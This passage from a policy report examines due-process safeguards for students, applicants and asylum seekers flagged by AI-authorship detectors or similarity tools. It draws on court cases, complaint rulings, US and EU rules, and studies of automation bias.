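In *Applicant VEAL of 2002* (2005), Australia's High Court dealt more directly with damaging information that a decision-maker claims not to have used. Someone had sent the immigration department a confidential letter accusing an asylum applicant from Eritrea of working for that country's government. The tribunal rejected his claim without telling him about the letter, and said it had given the letter no weight. The court held that this was unfair. The tribunal should have told him the substance of the accusation, though he had no right to see the letter or learn its author's name.

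By the same reasoning, an official who saw a software flag might have to disclose it even after deciding to ignore it. The three steps in *Matter of R-K-K-* apply only when a judge relies on the similarities, so a US applicant has less protection against a suspicion that influences a decision but is not mentioned in the reasons.

Legislation has since made the rules in Australia's Migration Act largely exhaustive on the matters they cover, which limits how far *VEAL* applies. Those rules generally require the review tribunal to give an applicant clear particulars of information that would be a reason for rejecting the claim, explain why it is relevant and invite a response. Exceptions include some confidential information.

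Revealing only the substance of confidential information also works less well for similar statements than for an informer's accusation. A person can deny working for a government without seeing the letter containing the accusation, but an applicant told only that their statement resembles another can't tell whether the match comes from a stock phrase, an interpreter's habit or a copied account of an arrest. They need to see the matching sentences, even if the other applicant's name stays hidden.

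## AI accusations in universities, and decisions made without a hearing

University students accused of using AI usually learn of the accusation and get some chance to answer it. In the United States, the procedure a university owes them depends partly on whether it is public or private.

Public universities are part of the state, so they must respect the constitutional right to due process. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the US Supreme Court held that a public school must tell a pupil facing even a short suspension what the charge is, explain the evidence if the pupil denies it, and listen to the pupil's side. Courts generally expect more procedure when the penalty is heavier. Private universities don't have this constitutional duty, but they are bound by their own rules. A New York court can overturn a private university's decision if it had no rational basis or the university did not substantially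 follow its rules. California also expects private schools to give an accused student notice and a chance to respond, according to the law firm LCW's case note *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025).

Judges defer to universities under both standards. They ask whether the university acted fairly and had reasonable grounds, and they rarely decide for themselves whether the student used AI.

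### What the Adelphi court decided

Orion Newby, whose history essay Turnitin scored as 100% AI, is autistic and was in a support program at Adelphi, a private university. On November 20, 2024, his professor asked him whether he had used Grammarly. The professor reported that Newby admitted using it but denied that AI had fabricated the essay. According to Newsday, however, Newby said he had told the professor that a tutor, not Grammarly, had helped with his grammar. The professor also wrote that the essay didn't sound like Newby or any other college student.

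Newby sent written objections to the university's academic integrity officer, citing the two detectors that had found no AI writing. One of them was Grammarly's own. On December 3 the officer notified him that he was responsible for a violation and had 30 days to attend a plagiarism workshop.

The professor then emailed Newby to say that he had expected the officer's team to review the file and reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they contested the claim a second time. He advised Newby to write back that AI had not written the essay. Newby appealed on December 5. Two days later the same officer rejected the appeal, saying that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

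Newby sued under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging arbitrary decisions and breaches of an institution's own rules, as LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record* (2026) explains. On January 28, 2026, the Supreme Court, Nassau County, found four faults in what Adelphi had done:

- The professor's email undermined the accusation on which everything else rested.
- Newby did not get the adviser of his choice that the university's Student Bill of Rights promised.
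- The officer did not consider the two contrary detector results.
- The officer who made the decision also ruled on the appeal.

Adelphi argued that the Student Bill of Rights didn't apply, because a separate code governed academic integrity. The judge read the general conduct code as covering plagiarism too.

The email is weaker evidence for Newby than the ruling suggests. The professor complained that nobody had independently reviewed his accusation, but he did not clearly say that he had changed his mind. The faults in the appeal are much clearer. An officer who has already found a student responsible is unlikely to give the case the fresh review that an appeal is meant to provide.

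The court annulled the finding, rescinded the sanction and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. He had also asked the university to reimburse his tuition, fees and costs, but the court denied every request it did not specifically address. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on the case. Few students could pay that much to overturn an order to attend a workshop, even when a second finding could lead to expulsion.

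Adelphi defended Turnitin's detector as accurate, but the court did not decide whether it was reliable or whether Newby had used AI. The judge said the officer had to consider the two contrary results, but not how much weight they deserved. The court might have upheld a finding supported by the same score if the officer had weighed all three results and explained why Turnitin's was more convincing, and if Newby had had an adviser and a different person had heard his appeal.

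Some reports overstate how widely the ruling applies. A news item reposted in Resource Assistance USA's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the ruling to a federal judge. Despite its name, the Supreme Court of Nassau County is a state trial court, and other courts don't have to follow its rulings. The court applied New York law and Adelphi's own codes, so its decision doesn't establish what the Constitution requires of a public university. The ruling describes only a meeting with the professor and an exchange of written messages, although Steptoe, a law firm, writes that Newby had a misconduct hearing.

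### The expulsion at Minnesota

The University of Minnesota, a public university, gave Haishan Yang much more procedure before expelling him, and he lost in both state and federal court. In August 2024 Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics, took an eight-hour qualifying exam that allowed class materials but banned AI. He took it remotely while traveling in Morocco, according to Gizmodo's *Minnesota Grad Student Expelled for Allegedly Using AI Is Suing School*.

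The four-member grading committee thought his answers were unlike his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. The graders also compared his answers with ChatGPT's. According to LCW, they found near-identical examples and phrasing, with identical wording in several places.

Yang denied using AI in a 35-page response. The university offered him an informal settlement that would have expelled him, but he chose a hearing. A student advocate represented him before a panel of five faculty members and students, and both sides questioned witnesses. The university introduced an AI-probability score over his objection, but Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel did not rely on detection software. Its members trusted the graders' ability to recognize AI writing. They also pointed to irrelevant sources, missing citations,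 repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony as evidence against him.

The exact matches were probably the best of this evidence, because Yang could read both texts and dispute the comparison. Their weight depends on how many ChatGPT answers the graders generated before finding them, and on how long and unusual the shared passages were, since two people answering the same exam question will use many of the same terms. Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped this because the panel "does not create new evidence". New answers might have shown whether such matches were easy to find, though the advocate could have prepared them beforehand.

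The graders' confidence in their own judgment is weaker evidence. Even among the five expert readers Russell and colleagues tested, one wrongly flagged 12% of human-written articles as AI-generated.

The federal court ruled in October 2025 that the university had satisfied due process by giving Yang detailed notice, an advocate, the chance to present evidence and an internal appeal. It did not hold that every public university must provide all four. Yang's complaint about the procedure was also premature, because he still had remedies under state law. He also argued that the decision was arbitrary, which required him to show bad faith or a substantial departure from academic norms. The judge dismissed that claim with prejudice, so Yang can't bring it again, according to Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025).

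Yang pursued one of those in the Minnesota Court of Appeals, which upheld the expulsion on February 2, 2026. He complained that he had received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. The court answered that he had known about the charges and the AI evidence for months. That means he knew what the university was accusing him of, but not necessarily that he had time to examine the material behind the link. The expulsion ended his legal status as an international student in the United States.

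A student suing the University of Michigan alleges that her instructor gave her outline to an AI and treated the resemblance between its essay and hers as proof that she had used AI, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), compiled by a company that sells help with essays. Her complaint names no detector. Two essays written from one outline will be alike even if the student wrote hers alone, so the resemblance would be almost no evidence of AI use (a likelihood ratio close to 1). In May 2026 the judge refused to suspend the discipline while the case continues.

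### The Yale suit

In spring 2024, Thierry Rignol, a French businessman in Yale's executive MBA program, took a four-hour final exam that allowed books but not the internet or AI. His lawsuit says a teaching assistant flagged his answers as too "long and elaborate", with nearly perfect punctuation and grammar. A professor then ran the students' answers through GPTZero, which rated some as probably AI-generated, according to Poets&Quants' *Denying Alleged AI Use, EMBA Student Sues Yale SOM Over Year-Long Suspension*.

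Yale's Honor Committee suspended Rignol for a year for "not being forthcoming" during its investigation, according to the Yale Daily News. The committee later found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him a failing grade in the course. Because the suspension, the heavier penalty, was for his conduct during the investigation, it might stand even if the GPTZero result was wrong.

The committee's view of Rignol's candor is independent evidence of AI use only if it rests on more than his denial, because an innocent student would also deny using AI. Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025) reports that Rignol alleges officials pressured him to confess. The teaching assistant's suspicion adds little to GPTZero's result if the same polished prose prompted both.

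Because Yale is private, Rignol's claims rest partly on contract and federal anti-discrimination law. He argues that GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers like him. No court has ruled on that argument. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to reinstate him while the case continued, finding that reinstatement would neither exonerate him nor repair his reputation, according to Law360's *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025). That November the judge paused the exchange of evidence while considering Yale's request to dismiss the suit, as Steele (2025) reports in *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*.

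The suit was still pending in August 2026, when eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) described its 13 counts as having "no end in sight". If Rignol defeats the motion to dismiss, he will still have to prove his allegations, because a judge deciding such a motion generally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true.

The Yale student also had to sue under his own name. The judge wrote that possible embarrassment did not by itself justify anonymity, according to Poets&Quants' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student’s AI-Linked Suspension*. The Michigan student can't sue anonymously either, Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reports. A student who goes to court to clear their name may therefore have to publicize an accusation that few people knew about.

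### Invented rulings in a Dubai thesis

A student in Dubai lost his case on evidence that anyone with access to a law library could check. In December 2023, while he was writing a master's thesis on international dispute resolution, his university accused him of submitting work that wasn't his own. An investigator concluded that he had generated parts of it with AI and copied other material without crediting the sources. The university dismissed him from the program.

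The student argued in court that AI-detection software was unreliable and that dismissal was too harsh. The Court of Appeal appointed an expert, who found that some of the judicial rulings cited in the thesis did not exist and that the student had misrepresented other rulings. On October 29, 2026, the Court of Cassation upheld the dismissal, holding that doubts about detectors did not invalidate the other evidence, according to Ali in *Dubai court upholds student's dismissal over AI-generated thesis misconduct*.

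The student objected that the expert should not have examined his references. The court disagreed, reasoning that the references were relevant to the integrity of the work. This is persuasive, since a law thesis that relies on nonexistent rulings is seriously flawed whoever wrote it. But the expert's report came long after the university had dismissed the student, so although it is good evidence that the outcome was justified, it is much weaker evidence that the university had a sound basis for its decision in 2024. The Adelphi judge, by contrast, looked only at how Adelphi had reached its decision.

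| Case | Detector result | Other evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelphi | Turnitin said 100% AI, and two others found none | The professor's view of the style, and a disputed admission about Grammarly | Finding annulled, January 2026 |
| Minnesota | A score that the panel did not rely on | Matches with ChatGPT answers, graders' judgment, irrelevant sources, inconsistent testimony | Expulsion upheld, February 2026 |
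| Yale | GPTZero rated some answers as probably AI | Length and polish of the answers, and a finding that the student was not forthcoming | Pending in August 2026 |
| Dubai | Detection software whose reliability the student disputed | Invented and misrepresented rulings, unacknowledged copying | Dismissal upheld, October 2026 |

GradPilot's tracker lists six US lawsuits over AI accusations against students and reports that, by mid-2026, no court had ruled a detector itself unlawful. Newby's was the only clear win for a student. One case is too few to show what a student needs to win, but in both Minnesota and Dubai the university's case would have held up without the detector score.

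### Complaints in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) for free and without a lawyer. The OIA examines whether the university followed its procedures and reached a reasonable decision. In July 2025 it published six summaries of complaints involving AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

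One of them, in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, concerned an autistic student who received a zero for an essay. The university's detector had flagged an earlier essay by the student, which the university accepted was written without AI. This mattered because a detector that wrongly flags a student's writing once may do so again. The disciplinary panel had used both the software and a comparison with the student's other work, but it had not shared all of this evidence with the student or properly considered the student's planning notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and when the university reconsidered the case it found no misconduct.

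An oral exam can be unfair too. After Turnitin flagged an international student's coursework, the university held an oral exam on the subject, decided the answers showed poor understanding, and gave the work a zero. The student said that a long time had passed since the submission, and that they had thought Grammarly was allowed because English was not their first language. The OIA upheld this complaint as well. The university had shared none of its evidence before the exam and had not asked how the student had prepared the work.

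In another case, a panel recorded that an international student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the transcript showed that the student had described using Google to find synonyms. The OIA also criticized the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. Aformeziem (2026) writes in *Catching the wrong students* that substantial research shows detectors are less reliable for these students. Recent tests of the leading commercial products are more reassuring, but the university still had to consider whether the product it used had this problem. The OIA upheld the complaint only in part, because the student had also received more help from another person than the proofreading policy allowed.

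The OIA rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted using AI in a dissertation without declaring it. The university had a clear written policy, had drawn the student's attention to it before, and had considered the student's notes and explanations. The student was disappointed to get no credit for being honest.

In the sixth summary, an MBA student ran a marker's feedback through a detector and complained that AI had written part of it. The university replied that it had not used AI and that its markers worked from a set template. The OIA did not uphold the complaint. Asylum applicants and students can give the same innocent explanation for formulaic prose, and they have as much right to have it considered fairly.

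The OIA's guidance, *Casework note*, puts the burden of proof on the university and tells it to give students all relevant evidence, including detector reports. It describes the number of AI complaints as low, and the OIA's 2026 statement, *System under strain highlighted*, reports no rapid growth. Low complaint numbers are poor evidence that false accusations are rare because, as the OIA suggests, students who receive a light penalty may not complain.

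India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, went further in a speech in Hyderabad on November 21, 2026, saying that universities should find no student guilty "on the word of a machine alone". Yadav reports in *AI detectors incorrectly flag essays of non-native English speakers* that he cited the 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, although that study found far higher error rates than the best current detectors have. His other reason was that a student can't meaningfully challenge a number that nobody can explain, which applies whatever the error rate. The speech was not a ruling, so it doesn't bind universities.

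### Why applicants get less protection

All these students already had a place at a university, so the university had to tell them it was taking something away. An applicant for admission, a job or a grant usually has nothing to lose yet in the legal sense. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the US Supreme Court held that due process protects a benefit only if the person has a legitimate claim of entitlement to it, not just a hope of receiving it. Even a public university can therefore usually reject an applicant without a hearing.

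Anti-discrimination law still applies to many of these decisions, but applicants need some evidence before they can use it. The federal law that lets US students inspect their education records doesn't help applicants get that evidence, because it excludes people who never attended the institution.

### The NIH policy on AI-written applications

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) will not consider a grant application if AI "substantially developed" the application or any section of it, because it doesn't regard such work as the applicant's original ideas. The rule applies to applications due on or after September 25, 2025. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year.

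The cap directly addresses the problem of researchers submitting dozens of AI-assisted applications at once. Enforcing it requires only counting, and a researcher can easily dispute a wrong count. The originality rule is much harder to enforce with the detection technology NIH says it uses, because the rule concerns whose ideas an application contains and a detector examines only its wording. The software may flag a scientist who designs an experiment and has a chatbot polish the description, yet miss someone who asks a chatbot for the whole idea and has it imitate their published papers.

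Universities have added their own checks. In its *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, the University of California, San Francisco, requires researchers to certify that an application contains their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section. Researchers still have to judge how much AI help is "substantial".

NIH can also penalize a researcher for AI text found after an award while the Office of Research Integrity is still determining whether misconduct occurred, according to UMass Lowell's *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*. Under federal misconduct rules, that researcher would at least be notified of the accusation and have a chance to comment on the evidence. An applicant whose proposal NIH declines to consider has no misconduct investigation to take part in, and can answer a flag only if NIH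 discloses it.

### Silent rejection

To contest a flag, a person has to know it exists, see what it was based on, and reach someone who can still change the decision. An ordinary rejection letter doesn't disclose the flag or its basis, or give a way to reach such a person.

Suppose a graduate program receives 10,000 applications for 1,000 places and rejects everyone its detector flags, without disclosing the flag. The detector wrongly flags 30 honest applicants. If they are as strong as the rest, about three of them would otherwise have been admitted. All 30 receive the same letter as the other rejected applicants, roughly 9,000 people in total. The three who lost a place have no way of knowing that the flag was the reason, and even someone who learned of a false flag would have trouble proving that it changed the outcome, since about 27 of the 30 would have been rejected anyway.

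The same difficulty arises when admissions officers act on suspicion without using detection software. Isley and colleagues had to compare thousands of applications to find an admissions penalty associated with AI-written essays, and no one can tell from an average penalty which applicants lost a place because of it.

Not telling people they were flagged also keeps the institution from discovering its mistakes. Adelphi's errors came to light because Newby knew about the charge and could object. The autistic student in England could produce planning notes for the same reason. An office that never tells applicants about flags will receive no appeals against them, whether its detector wrongly flags 0.8% of honest applicants or 12%, and it could easily take the lack of complaints as evidence that the detector is accurate.

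In hiring, the same false flag could recur at many employers. If someone sends one cover letter to 20 companies that use the same detector at the same threshold, and the detector misclassifies it once, it will probably do so all 20 times. Twenty human readers would be likely to disagree with one another. The applicant might blame their qualifications for the rejections. Many employers also have no stated rule against using AI in a cover letter, so even a correctly flagged applicant may have done nothing wrong. It is unclear how many employers screen applications this way.

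Institutions have a practical reason for not holding hearings. At the 56% flag rate from the 2025 admissions round, a program with 10,000 applicants would have to hold 5,600 hearings before it could fill its places. Admissions officers and grant reviewers also judge applicants against each other and don't normally explain their decisions to each person they turn down.

This is a good reason for not explaining why one essay ranked below another, but a less convincing one when the office rejects someone for breaking a rule. An officer who finds an essay bland can give it a low rating regardless of who wrote it. But if the applicant signed a statement that AI did not write the essay, rejecting them because it seems to have done so amounts to a finding of dishonesty. Minnesota held a full hearing before it made that finding about Yang.

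## Safeguards: what must be tested, disclosed and open to challenge

US courts use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, to decide how much procedure the government owes a person. They weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of preventing it. The test is also a practical way to work out which safeguards a flag needs.

### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it had tentatively decided that his disability had ended. He disputed this in writing. The agency stopped the benefits anyway, and he sued, arguing that he should have had a hearing first.

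The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. According to Constitutional Law Reporter, the majority said that due process is flexible and depends on three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrong decision, and the probable value of additional safeguards.
3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

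The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, compares Eldridge with the welfare recipients in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), who had won the right to a hearing before their payments stopped. Those recipients had no other income, and many could not write well enough to argue their case on paper. Disability benefits don't depend on poverty, and Eldridge would have received back pay if he had won later. His case also relied mainly on reports from doctors, who can easily put their findings in writing. The agency had given him its reasons and a summary of its evidence, and any representative he chose could read the whole file.

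The test can be written as a rough inequality. An extra step is worth taking when

w × r × H > C

Here w is the share of flags that are wrong, r is the chance that the step catches a wrong flag, H is the harm of acting on one, and C is the cost of the step for each flagged person. The Court did not reduce the test to arithmetic, and it said that financial cost alone doesn't decide the matter. But the inequality shows why the same step can be worth its cost in one setting but not in another.

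In the earlier example, a detector with a 0.8% false-positive rate screens 10,000 applicants. Suppose an hour spent asking each flagged person for drafts clears 70% of those wrongly flagged.

| Share who used AI | People flagged | Wrongly flagged | Cleared by the inquiry | Staff hours per person cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 169 | 79 | 55 | 3 |
| 56% | 5,075 | 35 | 25 | About 200 |

An office might reasonably refuse to spend 200 hours to save one person from being asked for a new essay, but that refusal would be much harder to defend if the work would prevent a wrongful expulsion.

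### An asylum denial, an expulsion and a rejected job application

| | Asylum denial | Expulsion from a public university | Rejected job application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Safety, and sometimes life | A degree, years of work and sometimes a visa | One chance at a job |
| Risk of error | Unknown for the similarity tools | Depends on the detector, the rules and how common AI use is | Similar, with the added problem of short, formulaic texts |
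| Value of more procedure | High, since the applicant may know who prepared the text | High, since the student may have drafts and can answer questions | Moderate, since many applicants could write a new sample |
| Cost | Small if a hearing will take place anyway | Moderate, with few cases | High if every applicant gets a hearing |

An asylum applicant has a stronger claim to a hearing than Eldridge did. Back pay could repair most of his loss, but nothing comparable helps someone the government wrongly returns to a country where the police torture them. The evidence is mostly the applicant's own testimony, and many applicants can't argue in written English, so they are closer to the welfare recipients in *Goldberg*. Due process applies in removal proceedings even though asylum is discretionary. Copying and translating the matching statement adds little to the cost of a hearing. The test therefore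 supports the notice, explanation and full review that *Matter of R-K-K-* requires. It also supports telling the applicant how many statements the government searched, which that decision doesn't require. The other applicant's safety also matters, but the government can protect it by hiding names while still disclosing the matching sentences.

A public university that wants to expel a student should hold an oral hearing before people who did not make the accusation, because the case usually depends on whether they believe the student. A zero on one essay does less damage and is easier to reverse, so written notice, a copy of the report, a conversation and an appeal to someone else would probably be enough, provided the university can't later use the finding to expel the student over a second minor case.

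A rejected job applicant usually has no legal entitlement to the job and so can't invoke the test. As a guide to fairness, though, it still supports some easy steps. An employer could tell applicants that it uses a detector, have a person read the flagged letters, and ask promising candidates for a short supervised writing sample.

### Nine safeguards

In *Goldberg*, the Court required notice with reasons, a chance to speak and confront witnesses, and the right to bring a hired lawyer. It also required an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing and explained the result. These requirements assume that the accused can question the source of the evidence. Nobody can cross-examine a detector, so a fair procedure also needs test results and records that let people check the detector's output.

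| Safeguard | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Testing on the population screened | An error rate that holds only for other writers or other kinds of text |
| A record of the tool, version, threshold and exact text | A score that nobody can reproduce, or one that a file conversion caused |
| The matching passages | Matches on form questions, quotations and stock phrases |
| Error rates stated beside the score | Reading "98% AI" as a 98% chance of misconduct |
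| Time, language help and a chance to explain | Suspicion of an honest template, interpreter or permitted use of AI |
| A decision-maker who can reject the flag | Automatic acceptance of the software's output |
| Written reasons | A flag that officials call a lead but use as proof |
| An appeal to a different person | Evidence that the first decision-maker ignored or misunderstood |
| Audits of outcomes by group | Mistakes that fall mainly on one group, or that nobody appeals |

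**Testing.** If a detector flags none of 300 independent human-written texts, that supports a claim that its false-flag rate is below about 1%. An institution that screens both fluent writers and people with limited English needs 300 texts from each group, because a pooled result could hide a high rate in the smaller one. An asylum agency could run an AI-authorship detector on statements from before 2022, and test a similarity tool with planted copies. Outside testers could run these tests under a confidentiality agreement.

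**Records.** The record should include the exact text the software received and the labels that counted as a flag. In the admissions study by Isley and colleagues, removing headers and repeated questions changed the labels on more than a thousand essays. For a similarity search, the record should also include the size of the collection and the criteria for choosing matches.

A useful statement of a tool's error rate describes the test and its limits. For example: "This version wrongly flagged 6 of 300 essays by first-year students. Nobody has tested it on essays translated by a chatbot." A panel can't tell from "99% accuracy" alone how often the tool wrongly flags honest people's work.

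A person whose text is flagged should have a chance to explain, and the time allowed should depend on what they have to find. A student may need a day to download a version history, while an asylum applicant may need months to trace an interpreter. Language help has to include the original English words as well as a translation.

**The decision-maker should be able to reject the flag.** The institution can check whether reviewers really have this power by counting how often they use it. If testing and the base rate suggest that about half the flags are wrong, but reviewers clear only 2% of flagged people, they are probably just approving the software's output. Reviewers should also record their view of the file before they see the score.

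**Reasons and appeal.** Decision-makers should state in writing whether the evidence would support the same result without the flag. An appeal will catch few errors if the officer who made the original decision also decides the appeal, as happened at Adelphi.

A fairness audit is better done by comparing how often a tool flags honest members of each group, which requires texts of known origin. Comparing overall flag rates isn't enough, because groups may differ in how much they use AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 0.8% and 1.6%, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 2,900 honest people in each group. Most graduate programs are too small for this and would have to pool their data.

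### Whether human review corrects the software

Experiments and field studies suggest that people catch some software errors and repeat others, although institutions often present human review as the solution.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations when these contradicted their training and other instruments, even though those instruments were always correct.

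*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports a more encouraging result from a child-abuse hotline, where some of the risk scores shown to call screeners were wrong. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even though overriding the recommendation required a supervisor's approval. They also had other information about the family, whereas a professor who has only an essay and a percentage has much less to check the percentage against.

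At Washington State University, a third of the AI cases that reached hearing boards from 2023 to 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector was the only evidence, according to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026). The figure excludes students who never reached a board, perhaps because they accepted a penalty to avoid a hearing, so it doesn't measure how many flags human review corrected.

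The Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *Mathews*, where the parties cited reversal rates for disability decisions ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for reconsidered decisions that people appealed. A university could likewise make its review look strict or lenient by choosing which cases to count.

None of these studies measured how asylum officers respond to similarity flags. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) cites research suggesting that AI recommendations heavily influence the final human decision. If that holds for asylum officers, the promise that an officer makes the final decision is a weak reason to drop the other safeguards.

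### Rules for US federal agencies

The main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They impose extra duties on agencies that use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions about rights or safety. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it for harm, train staff, provide fail-safes, and offer an appeal process and a way for users to give feedback. They had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply by April 3, 2026.

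These duties cover several of the nine safeguards, but an agency can avoid them by classifying a tool as not high-impact. The unofficial *Glossary* of a website for browsing the DHS inventory gives immigration screening as an example of a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, but the agency's chief AI officer can decide that a particular tool is not. DHS reclassified a database of visa applicants that officers search with facial recognition, explaining that the search results were not a principal basis for any decision. It also reclassified a border-control app without giving a reason, and deleted what it had published about managing the app's risks.

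USCIS could make the same argument for its sentence-similarity tool, since officers decide the claims. Just Security objects to a narrow reading of "a principal basis", a phrase whose wording covers an important factor as well as the predominant one. On the broader reading, a tool that regularly leads officers to refer applicants to court would probably count as a principal basis, even though an officer makes the final decision.

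DHS posted an updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. It listed over 50 high-impact uses and filled in most of the missing entries on risk management. This was some progress on the 2024 inventory, in which New America found no use of AI that offered people a way to contest the result. But DHS marked an appeal process as "not applicable" for an airport screening tool called Answer Engine. Even if DHS complied fully with the OMB memorandum, applicants wouldn't normally gain rights they could enforce in court, because such memoranda direct agencies.

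### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems include accuracy testing, record-keeping and human oversight. Its high-risk list includes tools for deciding admission to education, selecting job applicants and helping authorities examine asylum claims. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a listed system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them.

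The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explains how to apply the list. In asylum cases, a tool is high-risk if it judges whether a story is plausible and gives the examiner a credibility signal. A tool that only highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's current and earlier statements is exempt, unless it labels a difference as a credibility concern.

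The draft's examples don't cover similarities between different applicants. Software that picks one matching statement from 100,000 has already put two people under suspicion, so it is less neutral than software that highlights differences, though a vendor could argue that the two are equivalent. Under the draft, a system also influences the examination if it uses statements from a live case to flag or challenge evidence, which a similarity flag seems to do.

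The high-risk list covers software that monitors students for cheating during tests, but the draft excludes plagiarism checks on homework and essays, because students write these unsupervised and the check happens afterward. The same reasoning would exclude an AI-authorship detector used on university essays. A student given a zero because of a detector's score could argue that the detector helped to evaluate learning outcomes, which is a separate high-risk use, but the draft doesn't give that example.

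The EU AI Act covers admissions software more clearly. *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026), a set of slides by a legal officer at the Commission, gives automated review of applications as an example of a high-risk use. The EU rules may therefore protect an applicant whom a detector screens out, but not a student whom it helps to expel. US due process law, at least at public universities, protects the student but not the applicant.

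None of these high-risk duties apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for education, employment and migration systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national oversight. The law firm Cooley (2026) lists August 2, 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The original Act sets that date in its transitional rules for systems already on the market, so an asylum agency that buys a tool before December 2027 may have almost three more years to comply.

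The guidelines could also change. The Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company.

### The Workado case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has challenged Workado's advertised claim that its AI Content Detector was 98% accurate. The FTC's April 2025 complaint said that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Workado had said it developed the tool on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained or adapted to classify only academic writing.

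The FTC's commissioners approved a final order against Workado on August 28, 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). Under the order, Workado may not make claims about a detector's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports, the FTC says.

The order gives buyers a good reason to ask any vendor for its test results, and to check whether the tests used texts like their own. But it doesn't set a minimum accuracy or restrict what a university does with a score. Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. If 99% of essays are human, software that labels every essay "human" is 99% accurate and catches no AI writing.

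### Universities that switched detectors off

Some universities have stopped using AI-authorship flags. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, estimating that, at a 1% error rate, it would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had submitted the year before. Curtin University in Australia disabled the detector from January 2026 but kept Turnitin's text matching, which lets staff and students inspect the source of a match.

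Washington State canceled its contract in February 2026. Its detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments in one term, and a university memo quoted by Token Runner estimated that almost 1,500 had probably been falsely flagged. Like Vanderbilt's figure, this estimate applies a 1% error rate to every paper, as though none had been written with AI. Recent tests found lower rates for the best commercial detectors, so both estimates may be too high. The hearing results are a stronger argument for canceling because they show that flags were leading to cases the university could not prove.

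*SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that some South African universities have stopped using AI detectors and one never started. Many others say that a detector's result can't be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

Universities can leave Turnitin for reasons other than its accuracy. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton objected to the use of students' work to train AI, an accusation Turnitin denied. Arcadia University in Pennsylvania says in *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026) that it let its AI-detection contract lapse because of new terms. Newcastle and Westminster are also ending their Turnitin contracts, according to Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026).

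Disabling a central tool also doesn't stop staff from using another one. Yale's teaching center doesn't endorse AI detectors, yet the professor in the Yale business school case ran exam answers through GPTZero. A university that wants staff to stop using detectors needs a rule about evidence as well as a change to its software settings.

### Objections to the safeguards

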